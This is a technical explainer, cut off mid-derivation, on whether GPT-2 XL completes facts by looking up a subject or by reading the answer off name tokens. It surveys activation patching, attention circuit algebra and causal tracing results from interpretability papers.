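# Testing whether a language model looks up a fact about a subject or reads the answer off the name: activation patching, attention knockout and logit attribution

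## By which two routes can a language model complete a fact?

Language models predict the next piece of a text, and in doing so complete many statements of fact. Given "Thomas Ong is a citizen of", GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, correctly predicts "Singapore". Given "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of", it predicts "Japan", although a random name generator produced the name and Wikidata lists nobody who has it. Both prompts come from the PrISM datasets, which Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) built for *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* to study recalled facts separately from guesses. They class "Singapore" as recall and "Japan" as a name heuristic, a prediction based on what the name's form suggests rather than on knowledge of the person.

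A correct answer alone doesn't show whether the model recalled the fact or guessed it from the name. Ong is a common surname in Singapore, so a model that had stored nothing about this particular Thomas Ong might still have named the right country. Saynova and colleagues sorted their prompts by indirect signs, such as how many people had viewed the subject's Wikipedia page, which make recall likely but don't prove it. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained neural networks, offers more direct tests. Researchers alter an internal value while the model processes the prompt, then measure the effect on the answer.

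A fact of this kind has a subject (Thomas Ong), a relation (citizenship) and an attribute (Singapore). The two positions in the prompt that matter most for the tests are the last subject token, where the name ends, and the final position, where the model predicts the answer.

### From prompt to answer

GPT-2 XL is a transformer, the type of network used in nearly all current language models. It first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 entries. Names often take several tokens. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), for example, "Pietro Mennea" becomes Piet, ro, Men and nea. An embedding matrix then turns each token into a vector of 1,600 numbers.

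That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position to which all 48 layers add their output. For one position and layer ℓ,

x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ),

where a(ℓ) is the combined output of the layer's attention heads and m(ℓ) the output of its MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron). Layers only ever add to the stream. Whatever one of them has written therefore stays there until another cancels it, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and the same holds for the original embedding of the token.

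Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. For position i, a head computes a weight A(i, j) for each position j up to and including i, and adds to the stream the sum over j of

A(i, j) · W · x(j).

The attention weights depend on the prompt and determine where the head takes information from. The matrix W, called the OV circuit, is the same for every prompt and determines what the head writes when it attends to a given vector. No position can attend to a later one, so the vector at "Thomas" contains nothing about "Ong", and the model can first combine the whole name at the last subject token.

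An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The non-linearity matters for factual recall because it means the layer's response to "Thomas" and "Ong" together can differ from the sum of its responses to each.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. In the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist applied the same conversion to vectors from the middle of the network. This technique, known as the logit lens, gives a ranked list of tokens for any layer and position. In GPT-2, the lists tend to start as nonsense, then become shallow guesses with the right part of speech,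 and settle on something close to the final prediction well before the last layer.

The logit lens is an approximation. Its inventor warned that activations probably hold information that no list of tokens shows. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) calls the method unreliable because it yields no plausible predictions for the models BLOOM and GPT-Neo and because, even where it seems to work, a model may encode the same feature differently in different layers. An attribute missing from the list at an early layer may therefore still be present in the vector.

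Reading a vector also leaves open whether the model uses what the vector contains. Activation patching addresses that question by intervention. In its general form, it replaces an internal activation in one run of the model with the value from another run. For example:

1. Run the model on "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" and store the activations.
2. Run it on a prompt with a different subject, such as "Tommy Nilsson is a citizen of", and note the probability of "Singapore".
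3. Run the Nilsson prompt again, but overwrite one activation, say the residual stream at the last subject token after layer 20, with the stored value from the Ong prompt.

The effect of the patch is the probability of "Singapore" in step 3 minus its probability in step 2. Dividing this by the difference in probability between steps 1 and 2 gives the share of that difference that the patch restored. This keeps a few high-probability prompts from dominating the average. Researchers also patch in the opposite direction, from the Nilsson run into the Ong run, to test whether the answer depends on the original value. A cruder, related method is to set an activation to zero.

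A large effect in the example would show that the vector at "Ong" contains information that later layers can use to produce "Singapore". It would not show what that information is, because the patch transfers the whole vector, which includes both the embedding of the token "Ong" and everything that twenty layers have added to it.

### The two routes, and a third possibility

On the *enriched-subject route*, the model looks the subject up before it answers. Attention heads in early layers bring information from the earlier parts of the name to the last subject token. MLP layers at that token respond to the combined name and write facts about the subject into the residual stream, whether or not they are relevant to the prompt. When Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last token of "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron", "suit" and "Stark".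 Information about the relation reaches the final position separately. In later layers, attention heads at the final position attend to the enriched vector at the last subject token and extract the attribute that fits the relation. Geva and colleagues proposed this sequence based on evidence from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J (6 billion parameters).

On the *direct token route*, attention heads at the final position also attend to the name, but what they pick up is nearly unprocessed. A head's OV circuit maps the token "Ong" to a higher score for "Singapore", much as it might map "Hideyoshi" to a higher score for "Japan". Nothing has to combine "Thomas" with "Ong", and the model needs no stored record of the man. The result is a pattern of the kind that Elhage and colleagues call a skip-trigram, in which an earlier token and the current one together raise the score of a third. (Their own term "direct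 path" means something else, namely the contribution of the current token's embedding when it passes straight to the unembedding without any layer acting on it. At the final position that token is "of", so this path carries no information about the name.)

The direct token route works only if later layers can still access the identity of the name's tokens, and there is some evidence that they can. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma". When the phrase recurred, the model correctly predicted "plasma", but under the logit lens the word ranked first only in the very last layers. At its first occurrence, "plasma" also kept an unusually high rank through the network. The model had evidently preserved the token in enough detail to copy it late. This is one example of copying, so it is only weak evidence about how often GPT-2 uses name tokens to answer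 factual prompts.

The subject may also play hardly any part. GPT-2 XL completes "Balo Windhair has a citizenship of", which contains an invented name, with "Canada". Saynova and colleagues replaced the name with "He" or "She" and found "Canada" still among the ten most likely continuations. They classed the answer as prompt bias, meaning that the wording of the relation produces the prediction regardless of the subject. Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023, also predicts "Canada" for "Wanda Hagel holds a citizenship of". Any test of the two routes has to exclude such cases first, because a model could answer correctly about a real Canadian in the same way.

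### Why researchers suspected the names

The suspicion predates most work on the internals of these models and comes from work on BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT is a masked language model, which means it fills a gap in a sentence and can use the words on both sides. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, tested it on LAMA, a benchmark of facts rewritten as sentences with a gap. BERT did so well that they suggested such models might one day replace databases of facts extracted from text. In one comparison, the larger BERT model had the correct answer among its top ten predictions for 57.1% of questions, against 63.5% for a dedicated question-answering system that could search for documents.

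Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) doubted in *E-BERT* that these scores measured knowledge. They asked the smaller BERT model for the native languages of five French-speaking actors. It gave French for Jean Marais, but Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez, Albanian for Orane Demazis and English for Annick Alane. People with Italian-sounding names often do speak Italian, so guesses based on names score fairly well on a benchmark of real people.

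To measure the effect, they deleted questions whose answers could be guessed from the subject's name. One filter removed every question whose answer appears inside the name, as "Apple" does in "Apple Watch". It removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers. Another filter, for questions about people, inserted each part of the person's name into the prompt "[X] is a common name in the following language" (or "country" or "city"). If the correct answer was among BERT's top three predictions for any part, the filter removed the original question. It removed 58% of the questions about native language and 56% of those about nationality.

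The smaller model's top answer was correct for 29.2% of all the questions, 22.3% of those left after the string filter and 20.2% of those left after both filters. For the larger model the figures were 30.6%, 24.6% and 23.0%. As a control, Poerner and colleagues gave BERT a single vector for each subject, derived from Wikipedia's text and links, in place of the tokens of its name. This version scored 29.1% on the full benchmark and 28.2% on the filtered one, so the deleted questions were easier mainly because the model could see the name, rather than because, say, their subjects were less obscure.

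Most of the overall fall came from questions whose answer is contained in the subject's name, and only about two points came from the filter for personal names. However, that filter applied to just seven relations, while the averages cover all of them. It also removed questions that BERT could have answered from the name, whether or not it did. The remaining 20.2% suggests that BERT had stored a good number of facts that its associations with the names do not explain.

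Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, studied the wording of the prompts. Because a few common answers dominate each relation in LAMA, they built a second dataset, WIKI-UNI, with the same 41 relations but with each answer equally frequent within its relation. The distribution of the larger BERT model's predictions barely changed. On average, its five most frequent predictions for a relation covered 52.18% of the questions in WIKI-UNI, while the five most frequent correct answers covered 7.78%. Its precision, the share of its top answers that were correct, was 30.36% on LAMA and 16.47% on WIKI-UNI.

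Cao and colleagues then masked the subject, leaving prompts such as "[MASK] was born in [MASK]", and compared the resulting probabilities with the model's predictions when it could see the subjects. The correlation exceeded 0.6 in more than half of the relations. They call the process "guided guessing", in which the prompt sets the distribution of answers and the subject has a moderate influence on it. The prompt's wording can therefore matter a great deal. For citizenship, the template "x is y citizen" produced no correct answers on LAMA, whereas "x returned to y", which does not express citizenship, produced 43.58% correct answers.

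Both studies examined what BERT predicts, not how it arrives at the prediction. The correlations describe whole relations, so they cannot identify the individual answers for which the subject was decisive. Cao and colleagues left GPT-type models to future work. The two studies did establish that a correct answer is weak evidence of a lookup. This applies equally to experiments on GPT-2 XL whose prompts were selected only because the model completes them correctly.

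### Route and knowledge are separate questions

Either route could carry a fact about an individual or a statistic about people with similar names, so the route alone doesn't show whether the model knows the answer or is guessing. In the enriched-subject route, MLP layers at the last subject token could write "Japanese" in response to the form of the name "Hirashima Hideyoshi", and later heads would read it out exactly as they would a stored fact. In the direct token route, the weights of an attention head could store a true fact about one well-known subject. The examples below illustrate the four combinations of route and content, but nobody has traced these particular answers through the model.

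| | What arrives is a fact about the individual | What arrives is a statistic about the name |
|---|---|---|
| **Enriched-subject route** | MLP layers respond to "Thomas Ong" as a whole and write "Singapore" at the last subject token; a later head reads it | MLP layers respond to the Japanese form of "Hirashima Hideyoshi" and write "Japan"; a later head reads it |
| **Direct token route** | For "Arthur Schopenhauer works in the field of", a head maps the surname's tokens straight to "philosophy" | A head maps the token "Ong" straight to "Singapore", whoever the bearer is |

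The lower left cell is the least intuitive, and Geva and colleagues offer some evidence for it. They took cases where the attention output at the final position, read through the unembedding, had the model's answer as its top token. They then multiplied out each head's OV circuit to see which output tokens it associates with which input tokens. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head had the answer among the ten strongest outputs for one of the subject's tokens. Attention weights can therefore hold associations between subjects and attributes that many researchers had expected to find only in MLP layers.

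Geva and colleagues call this calculation an approximation because it used plain token embeddings, while in a real run the heads receive vectors that earlier layers have already processed. Also, a stored link between a name token and a country could just as well be a statistic about the name as a fact about the subject.

The boundary between the columns is not always sharp either. Saynova and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL associates the invented names "Nina Schopenhauer" and "Roch Chagnon" with philosophy and anthropology respectively. They suspect the model confuses these names with those of Arthur Schopenhauer and the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. The association with philosophy is right for Arthur but has no basis for Nina. It is therefore reasonable to require, as a minimum for knowledge of an individual, that the answer changes when the prompt names somebody else with the same surname.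 An association with the surname alone fails this standard, even if the model learned it from texts about one real person.

### What each route predicts

Interfering with the model should affect a correct answer differently depending on which route produced it. Four interventions are particularly useful for telling the routes apart, although none is decisive alone.

Removing the early MLP updates means setting the MLP output at the last subject token to zero across a run of early layers. The enriched-subject route depends on these updates, so the answer's score should fall if the model uses that route. The direct token route relies on the token's embedding, which stays in the residual stream, so the score should change little. A fall still wouldn't show that the model knows the fact, because the MLP layers may have guessed the answer from the name, and zeroing their output would remove that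 guess too.

Blocking attention means zeroing the attention weights from the final position to the subject's tokens in the later layers. This shows whether information passes from the name to the final position in those layers. Both routes use that connection, so blocking it should make the model less likely to give the answer in either case, unless the direct token route has already carried its information to the final position in earlier layers.

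The third intervention lets the later heads attend to the subject as usual but replaces the processed vectors with the raw embeddings of the name's tokens. The two routes' predictions differ most clearly in this test. A negative result is still open to dispute, because heads on the direct token route may normally receive tokens that have passed through a layer or two, and they may handle raw embeddings badly for that reason alone.

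Swapping one part of the name requires no access to the model's internals. Either the first name or the surname can reveal the answer. In the questions that Poerner and colleagues deleted, BERT linked "Nilsson" but not "Tommy" to Swedish, and "Harumi" but not "Inoue" to Japan. If the model still answers "Singapore" when "Thomas Ong" becomes an invented "Tommy Ong", but not when it becomes "Thomas Nilsson", the surname was probably enough. The swap is better evidence about what the model knows than about which route it uses, because MLP layers that respond only to the surname would produce the same pattern.

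The table also includes answers that come from the relation's wording alone. These should withstand all four interventions, which makes them a useful control.

| Intervention | Enriched-subject route | Direct token route | Relation's wording alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove early MLP updates at the last subject token | Answer's score falls sharply | Little change | Little change |
| Block late attention from the final position to the subject | Falls sharply | Falls, unless earlier heads have already moved the tokens | Little change |
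| Give later heads the raw name embeddings | Falls sharply | Largely survives, if the heads can use raw embeddings | Little change |
| Swap one part of the name | Falls whichever part changes, if the MLP layers wrote a fact about the individual; otherwise as for the direct token route | Falls only if the swap removes the part that suggests the answer | Little change |

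## How could name tokens produce the answer without a lookup of the person?

The direct token route needs only embeddings, attention heads and an unembedding. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with only these parts, so no MLP layers, and at most two layers. They worked out how to read the models' behaviour from the weights. Their derivation leaves out biases and layer normalization, which rescales each vector before it enters a layer.

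### From weights to a table of tokens

Take a model with a single attention layer. Let E be the embedding matrix, U the unembedding matrix and W_h the OV circuit of head h. Let t(j) be the vector that picks out the token at position j, with a 1 in that token's place and zeros elsewhere. At the final position i, the residual stream holds the embedding of the current token plus whatever the heads have added, so

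logits(i) = U · [ E t(i) + Σ_h Σ_j A_h(i, j) · W_h E t(j) ].

Multiplying out the brackets gives

logits(i) = (U E) t(i) + Σ_h Σ_j A_h(i, j) · (U W_h E) t(j).

This step, called path expansion, rewrites a product of layers as a sum with one term for each path from an input token to the output.

The term U E is the direct path, which depends only on the current token. It can reflect which tokens tend to follow that one, such as "Obama" after "Barack", but it adds no information about the subject.

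Every other term contains a matrix U W_h E, a table with a column for each input token and a row for each output token. Each entry is how much head h raises the output token's logit per unit of attention to the input token. With GPT-2's vocabulary, each head's table has about 2.5 billion entries. They cannot all vary independently, because everything the head moves passes through a vector of typically 64 or 128 numbers.

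The QK circuit determines where the head attends. It is a matrix Q_h that assigns a score to each pair of positions,

s(i, j) = (E t(i))ᵀ Q_h (E t(j)),

and a softmax over all positions j up to i turns the scores into attention weights. Multiplying out Eᵀ Q_h E gives another token-to-token table, which shows how strongly each current token draws the head to each earlier token.

A skip-trigram combines an entry from each table. If the QK table has a high score for "of" attending to "Ong", and the OV table links "Ong" to "Singapore", the head implements "Ong ... of → Singapore". Among the largest entries in their trained models, Elhage and colleagues found "Israel ... K → nes", which helps spell "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. But by one measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were largely copying, a simpler behavior in which a head raises the score of the token it attends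 to.

Because the two tables are separate, a head can't fully adapt its output to the current token. If one head raises both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay", it must also raise "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind". Likewise, a head that used "Ong" to raise "Singapore" after "of" and "Mandarin" after "speaks" would also raise "Mandarin" after "of". Another part of the model, such as a head that attends to "citizen" and raises all countries, would have to correct the mistake.

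Deeper models have the same terms, one for each head in each layer, and path expansion adds terms for longer paths. One head might carry information about "Ong" to the position of "citizen", and a later head might carry it to "of". Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head because it behaves like a single head whose OV circuit is the product of the pair's OV circuits. They removed the effect of these pairs in a two-layer model and found that it contributed little, but such pairs may matter more in larger models.

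### Two name tokens and two countries

Suppose "Sven" and "Ong" are each a single token, and that at the last token of "Sven Ong is a citizen of", an attention head gives 0.3 of its attention to "Sven", 0.6 to "Ong" and 0.1 to tokens that affect neither country's logit. Suppose the head's OV table has these hypothetical entries: 4 for Sweden and −1 for Singapore under "Sven", and −1 for Sweden and 5 for Singapore under "Ong".

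| | Sweden | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| "Sven" | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 | 0.3 × (−1) = −0.3 |
| "Ong" | 0.6 × (−1) = −0.6 | 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 |
| Total | 0.6 | 2.7 |

The head puts Singapore 2.1 logits ahead of Sweden. If nothing else in the model separates the two countries, the softmax makes Singapore about eight times as likely as Sweden, since e^2.1 ≈ 8.2. The outcome depends on attention as well as on the associations. With 0.6 of the attention on "Sven" and 0.3 on "Ong", Sweden would get 2.1 logits and Singapore 0.9.

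The head never uses the fact that the two tokens form one name. For a given amount of attention, "Ong" adds the same amount to Singapore's score after "Sven" as after "Thomas". If "Thomas" has entries of zero for both countries, the head's output puts Singapore ahead by 3.6 logits for anyone named Thomas Ong.

### What adding scores cannot do

A thought experiment from Elhage and colleagues helps to show exactly where this kind of addition fails. Run the model once and record its attention weights. Then run it again, but use the recorded weights instead of computing new ones. The logits are now a linear function of the tokens, so each part of a name makes its own contribution regardless of the other parts. (With layer normalization, the rescaling factors have to stay fixed as well.)

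Now take four people who share two first names, A and B, and two surnames, X and Y. AX and BY play basketball, while AY and BX play tennis. Let D be the logit for basketball minus the logit for tennis. If the attention weights are the same in all four prompts, then

D = c + f(first name) + g(surname),

where f and g are the contributions of the two parts of the name and c covers the rest of the prompt. To get all four people right, the model needs

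1. c + f(A) + g(X) > 0
2. c + f(B) + g(Y) > 0
3. c + f(A) + g(Y) < 0
4. c + f(B) + g(X) < 0

Adding inequalities 1 and 2 gives 2c + f(A) + f(B) + g(X) + g(Y) > 0. Adding 3 and 4 requires the same expression to be less than zero, so no set of scores can satisfy all four inequalities. Adding more heads doesn't change this, because f and g already include every head's contribution. Adding more attention layers doesn't change it either, as long as the attention weights stay fixed.

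The size of the error also follows from the algebra, because additive scores always obey

D(AX) + D(BY) = D(AY) + D(BX).

Suppose the model gets three people right by a margin of one logit each, so that D is 1 for AX, 1 for BY and −1 for AY. Then D must be 3 for BX, so the model would predict basketball more confidently for this tennis player than for either basketball player.

Additive scores can reproduce 14 of the 16 ways to assign two sports to the four people, failing only on crossed answers like these. Larger groups are harder to fit. A hundred first names and a hundred surnames make 10,000 possible people, but their additive scores contain only 199 independent values. Additive scores work fairly well for nationality, since a person's first name and surname often point to the same country. A person's sport has much less to do with the name, so athletes are a better test of whether a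 model combines the parts of the name.

An MLP layer can remove the limit at any position that has received both parts of the name. Imagine a neuron that receives 1 if the first name is A and another 1 if the surname is X, and outputs max(0, input − 1). Its output is 1 for AX and 0 for the other three people. With a similar neuron for BY, the formula

D = −1 + 2 · neuron(AX) + 2 · neuron(BY)

gives the right sign for all four. The neurons in GPT-2 XL use a smoother function, but the principle is the same.

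### When attention depends on the name

The proof assumes fixed attention weights, but in a normal run they depend on the tokens. A head's weights add up to one, so when one token attracts more attention, the others receive less. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the attention pattern therefore depends on every token the head could attend to. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) credits Shlegeris with the argument that this dependence lets a one-layer attention-only transformer represent more than a skip-gram model can.

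For example, two heads at the final position can classify all four athletes correctly with the following settings and very low attention scores for every token outside the name.

| Token | Head 1: attention score | Head 1: raises | Head 2: attention score | Head 2: raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | very low | nothing | very high | nothing |
| B | very high | nothing | very low | nothing |
| X | medium | basketball | medium | tennis |
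| Y | medium | tennis | medium | basketball |

For AX, head 1 attends almost entirely to X and raises basketball, while head 2 attends to A and adds nothing. For BX, head 1 attends to B instead, and head 2 attends to X and raises tennis. AY and BY work in the same way. The model has no MLP layer and never combines the two names at one position, yet it gives four correct answers that no sum of fixed scores could produce.

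One head would not be enough. Each attention weight is exp(s_j) divided by a total Z, which is the sum of such terms over all positions. Let v_j be the OV table's entry for basketball minus its entry for tennis at token j, and let c be the contribution of the current token through U E. Multiplying D by Z gives

Z · D = Σ_j exp(s_j) · (c + v_j).

Since Z is always positive, the sum on the right has the same sign as D. The sum also has a separate term for each token, so the four inequalities contradict one another as before.

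Training can produce heads that split a task in a similar way, at least on a very small scale. Adhikari trained one-layer attention-only models on sequences such as "John Mary Mary", which the model had to complete with the name that occurs only once. Every training batch contained all 60 possible sequences, built from six names. A model with one head gave each of the two names in a sequence a probability of about 50%. It attended to both about equally, and their contributions to the logits averaged out. A model with two heads answered every sequence correctly. One head mostly raised the logits of both names, and the other mostly raised the correct name's logit and lowered the incorrect one's.

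Adhikari's claim that no skip-gram model can do this task is true only if the patterns ignore position. If they can use position, fixed scores are enough. A name gains a point for appearing in the first or second place and loses a point for appearing in the third, so in "John Mary Mary", John scores 1 and Mary scores 0. The experiment is therefore good evidence that two heads together can do a task that one head can't, but it doesn't show a trained model solving a problem of the crossed kind.

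Defenders of the skip-trigram description reply that skip-trigrams are still the right units, but that they compete for attention, and one with a high attention score can block one with a lower score. They accept the mathematics of the example, so the remaining disagreement is over how much a researcher can learn by reading the tables entry by entry. Head 1's OV table links B to neither sport, so a list of the head's skip-trigrams would leave B out, even though B is the token that switches the head off. To discover B's role, the researcher has to know which tokens appear together in a prompt, and the weights alone don't contain that information.

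Crossed answers therefore don't strictly prove that a model uses its MLP layers. The two-head solution reserves one head for each first name. Other versions may need fewer heads, but this still seems an unlikely way to store the sports of thousands of athletes.

### Name associations in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J

The links that Geva and colleagues found between name tokens and answers are entries in such OV tables. They looked at extraction events, which are cases where the attention output already has the answer as its top token. They found a link in about 30% of these events in GPT-2 XL and in 39% in GPT-J. The links in GPT-2 XL were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45.

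Seven heads in GPT-2 XL each extracted the answer for at least 10% of the prompts, and the strongest entries in their tables include hundreds of factual associations. One head, in layer 31, links "Hiro" to "Japanese", "oglu" to "Turkish" and "von" to "German". It links "Sven" to "Swedish", but also to "Norwegian" and "Danish". A model that guessed nationality from names would need entries like these. Another head, in layer 43, contains mostly geographic associations, such as "Helsinki" with "Finnish" and "Blackhawks" with "Chicago".

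Examples for individual subjects are more mixed. A head in layer 37 links "iPod" to "Apple", which is a fact about the product. A head in layer 44 links the "van" in "Philippus van Limborch" to "Amsterdam", which looks like a generalization about Dutch names. For the baseball player Barry Zito, a head in layer 33 links the fragment "ito" to "pitcher" and "MLB", but also to "RPGs" and "Bethesda", which suggest video games. Such mixtures are unsurprising when a head must compress billions of entries into a small vector.

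The percentages would be easier to interpret with a baseline. If Geva and colleagues had also paired subjects with wrong answers, the comparison would show how many matches arise by chance, or because some answers rank highly for many tokens.

They also examined the embeddings of the name tokens before any layer had processed them. For each subject, they collected Wikipedia paragraphs that mention it and removed common words and very short tokens, which left an average of 1,154 candidate attributes per subject for GPT-2 XL and 1,073 for GPT-J. They then converted each embedding into a ranked list of tokens and counted how many of the top 50 were among the candidates.

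| Vector | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Best single token of the name | 19.3% | 28.6% |
| Mean of all the name's tokens | 4.1% | 11.5% |

By comparison, the rate at the last subject token approaches 50% in the later layers of both models. A list of 50 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary would score about 2%, so the embeddings contain some relevant information. The best-token figures probably overstate how much, because they are based on the most favourable token of each name. The procedure also doesn't exclude the name itself from the candidates, and an embedding tends to rank its own token highly. Finally, the measure counts any word associated with the subject, even if it doesn't answer a question that the model has to complete.

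### Why an entry in the weights is not evidence of use

The OV tables assume unprocessed tokens, but most of the heads in question in GPT-2 XL are in the second half of the network, where the vector at a name token includes the output of more than twenty layers. Because the OV circuit is linear, its output before layer normalization splits into two parts:

W_h x(j) = W_h E t(j) + W_h · (everything that earlier layers added at position j).

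The table describes only the first part. A head may have the right entry for "Ong" and still write "Singapore" almost entirely because of the second part, which would be the enriched-subject route. Earlier layers might also have removed much of the original embedding. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads clear information from the residual stream by writing its negative. Even if the embedding remains, other layers add to the vector, and layer normalization then reduces the embedding's share of the head's input.

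The table also leaves out attention. A strong link between "Ong" and "Singapore" has no effect when the head attends somewhere else. The search by Geva and colleagues did not test whether each matching head attended to the matching token.

Missing entries are also inconclusive. In about 70% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL, no head had the answer among its ten strongest outputs for a name token. The model could still have used the direct token route in some of these cases, for example if several heads each contributed a little, or if a head responds properly to "Ong" only after the first layer has processed it. Settling this requires an intervention such as activation patching.

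## What does causal tracing show about the last token of the subject?

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens to hide the subject, then restored one activation at a time and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. In GPT-2 XL, restoring the residual stream at the last subject token in a middle layer recovered almost half of the lost probability on average. They concluded that MLP layers at this token recall properties of the subject, which attention in later layers copies to the final position. Geva and colleagues worked out the details of this enriched-subject route a year later.

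### Three runs of the model

To trace a fact with correct answer o, the researcher runs the model three times on the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual and the researcher stores every activation. Call the probability of the answer P(o).
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds Gaussian noise to the embedding of each subject token. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. The answer now has a lower probability, P*(o).
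3. In the restored run, the researcher adds the noise again but overwrites the residual stream at one position i, after one layer ℓ, with its clean value. Everything after that point runs normally, and the answer has the probability P*(o; i, ℓ).

The total effect is the probability that the noise removes, and the indirect effect is the part that the restored state brings back:

TE = P(o) − P*(o)

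IE(i, ℓ) = P*(o; i, ℓ) − P*(o)

For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a probability of 0.923 for "Seattle" in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 0.922. The last subject token is "le", the second half of "Needle". If restoring the residual stream there after layer 15 raised the probability to a hypothetical 0.600, the indirect effect would be 0.599, or 65% of the total effect. Repeating this restoration for every position and layer gives a grid of indirect effects.

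### Results in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, using ten noise samples for each. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The remaining 8.47% roughly measures how much the wording of the relation contributes, although some trace of the name may survive the noise.

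They also restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention layers separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. The table shows the average effects, with layers numbered from 0 to 47.

| Restored activations | Position | Layer at the peak | Average indirect effect | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one layer | Last subject token | 15 | 8.7 points | 47% |
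| MLP outputs, ten layers | Last subject token | 17 (centre) | 6.6 points | 35% |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last subject token | not given | 1.6 points | 9% |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Final position | 32 (centre) | 8.0 points | 43% |

(The paper is inconsistent about the first row. Its appendix says that restoring the state at layer 15 raises the answer's probability to 15.0%, which would be an effect of only about 6.5 points.)

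The shares in the last column can't be added up, because information that passes through the last subject token may later pass through the final position too. Meng and colleagues weren't surprised by the late peak, because restoring the last vector at the final position brings back the clean prediction by construction. They discovered the early peak, which occurs many layers before the prediction and often several tokens away from it.

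Individual facts vary a good deal around these averages, and for some the decisive states were at an earlier token of the subject. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric they were at "Mitsubishi", and for the maker of Windows Media Player they were at "Windows". The model's answer for where Madame de Montesson died seemed to depend mainly on "Madame", which looks more like a guess from a French title than recall of a fact about her. In another case, no part of the name was decisive, and the model seemed to guess the piano from the word "performing" in the prompt. The 1,000 "known" facts therefore probably include some guesses. Saynova and colleagues later ran causal tracing on recall and guesses separately.

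*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that many individual traces don't divide clearly into an early MLP site and a late attention site, and that MLP layers also have an effect at the late site, though a weaker one. The peak layer also varies with the wording of the prompt. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), three ways of asking for the Eiffel Tower's location produced peaks at layers 16, 12 and 20, and two ways of asking about the Space Needle produced peaks at layers 18 and 14. If each fact is stored in one place, at least some of these peaks must be in the wrong place. The early site is therefore better understood as a broad range of layers than as the place where a particular fact is stored.

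### Why a high score doesn't identify the route

Restoring a state tests whether it is enough to bring back the answer when the rest of the subject is noisy, but not whether the clean run depends on that state alone. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the difference with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the two words together. The clean run needs the head and both embeddings as well as the neuron, but restoring the neuron's output is enough to recover "Prize" because that output already includes their contributions.

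The vector restored at layer 15 includes what layers 0 to 14 computed, so a peak there could come entirely from those earlier layers and doesn't show that layer 15 looked up the fact. The clean run may also carry the same information through another position, in which case losing the state at the last subject token would have little effect on the answer. Patching that token's state from the corrupted run into the clean one would test this.

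A restored state can also have a high indirect effect just because it still includes the token's embedding, which carries information about the name. This is clearest when the subject is a single token. The noise then affects only that token, so restoring its embedding recreates the clean input exactly. The indirect effect therefore equals the total effect, whether the model looks up a fact about the subject or reads the answer off the name.

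Longer names weaken this argument but don't remove it. Restoring the vector at "Ong" returns the surname, and an attention head on the direct token route could read "Singapore" off it. Earlier heads may also have copied "Thomas" to the same position, where later layers could use it without looking up the man. The Space Needle is a better case, because the fragment "le" has little to do with Seattle. If restoring the state at that token recovers the answer, earlier layers must at least have brought in the rest of the name. But they could have done that without recalling any fact about the Space Needle.

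The separate MLP result is more informative because restoring only the MLP outputs to their clean values leaves the noisy embedding in the residual stream, so the recovery can't come from the token's original embedding. However, an MLP layer might just write the token's identity into the stream in another form. GPT-2's first MLP layer is a likely candidate, since *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) notes that it strongly affects the output whatever the task. Meng and colleagues therefore needed to test whether later attention heads can use a clean name that the MLP layers haven't processed.

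### The severing experiment

Their test restores a clean state at the last subject token but prevents later MLP layers at that token from responding to it:

1. Run the model with the noise and store the MLP outputs at the last subject token.
2. Run it again with the same noise and restore the clean residual stream at that token after layer ℓ.
3. In every later layer, replace the MLP output at that token with the stored, corrupted one. The MLP layers at other positions work normally.
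4. Compare the indirect effect with the effect of restoring the same state without step 3.

After step 3, the vector at the last subject token in a later layer L is

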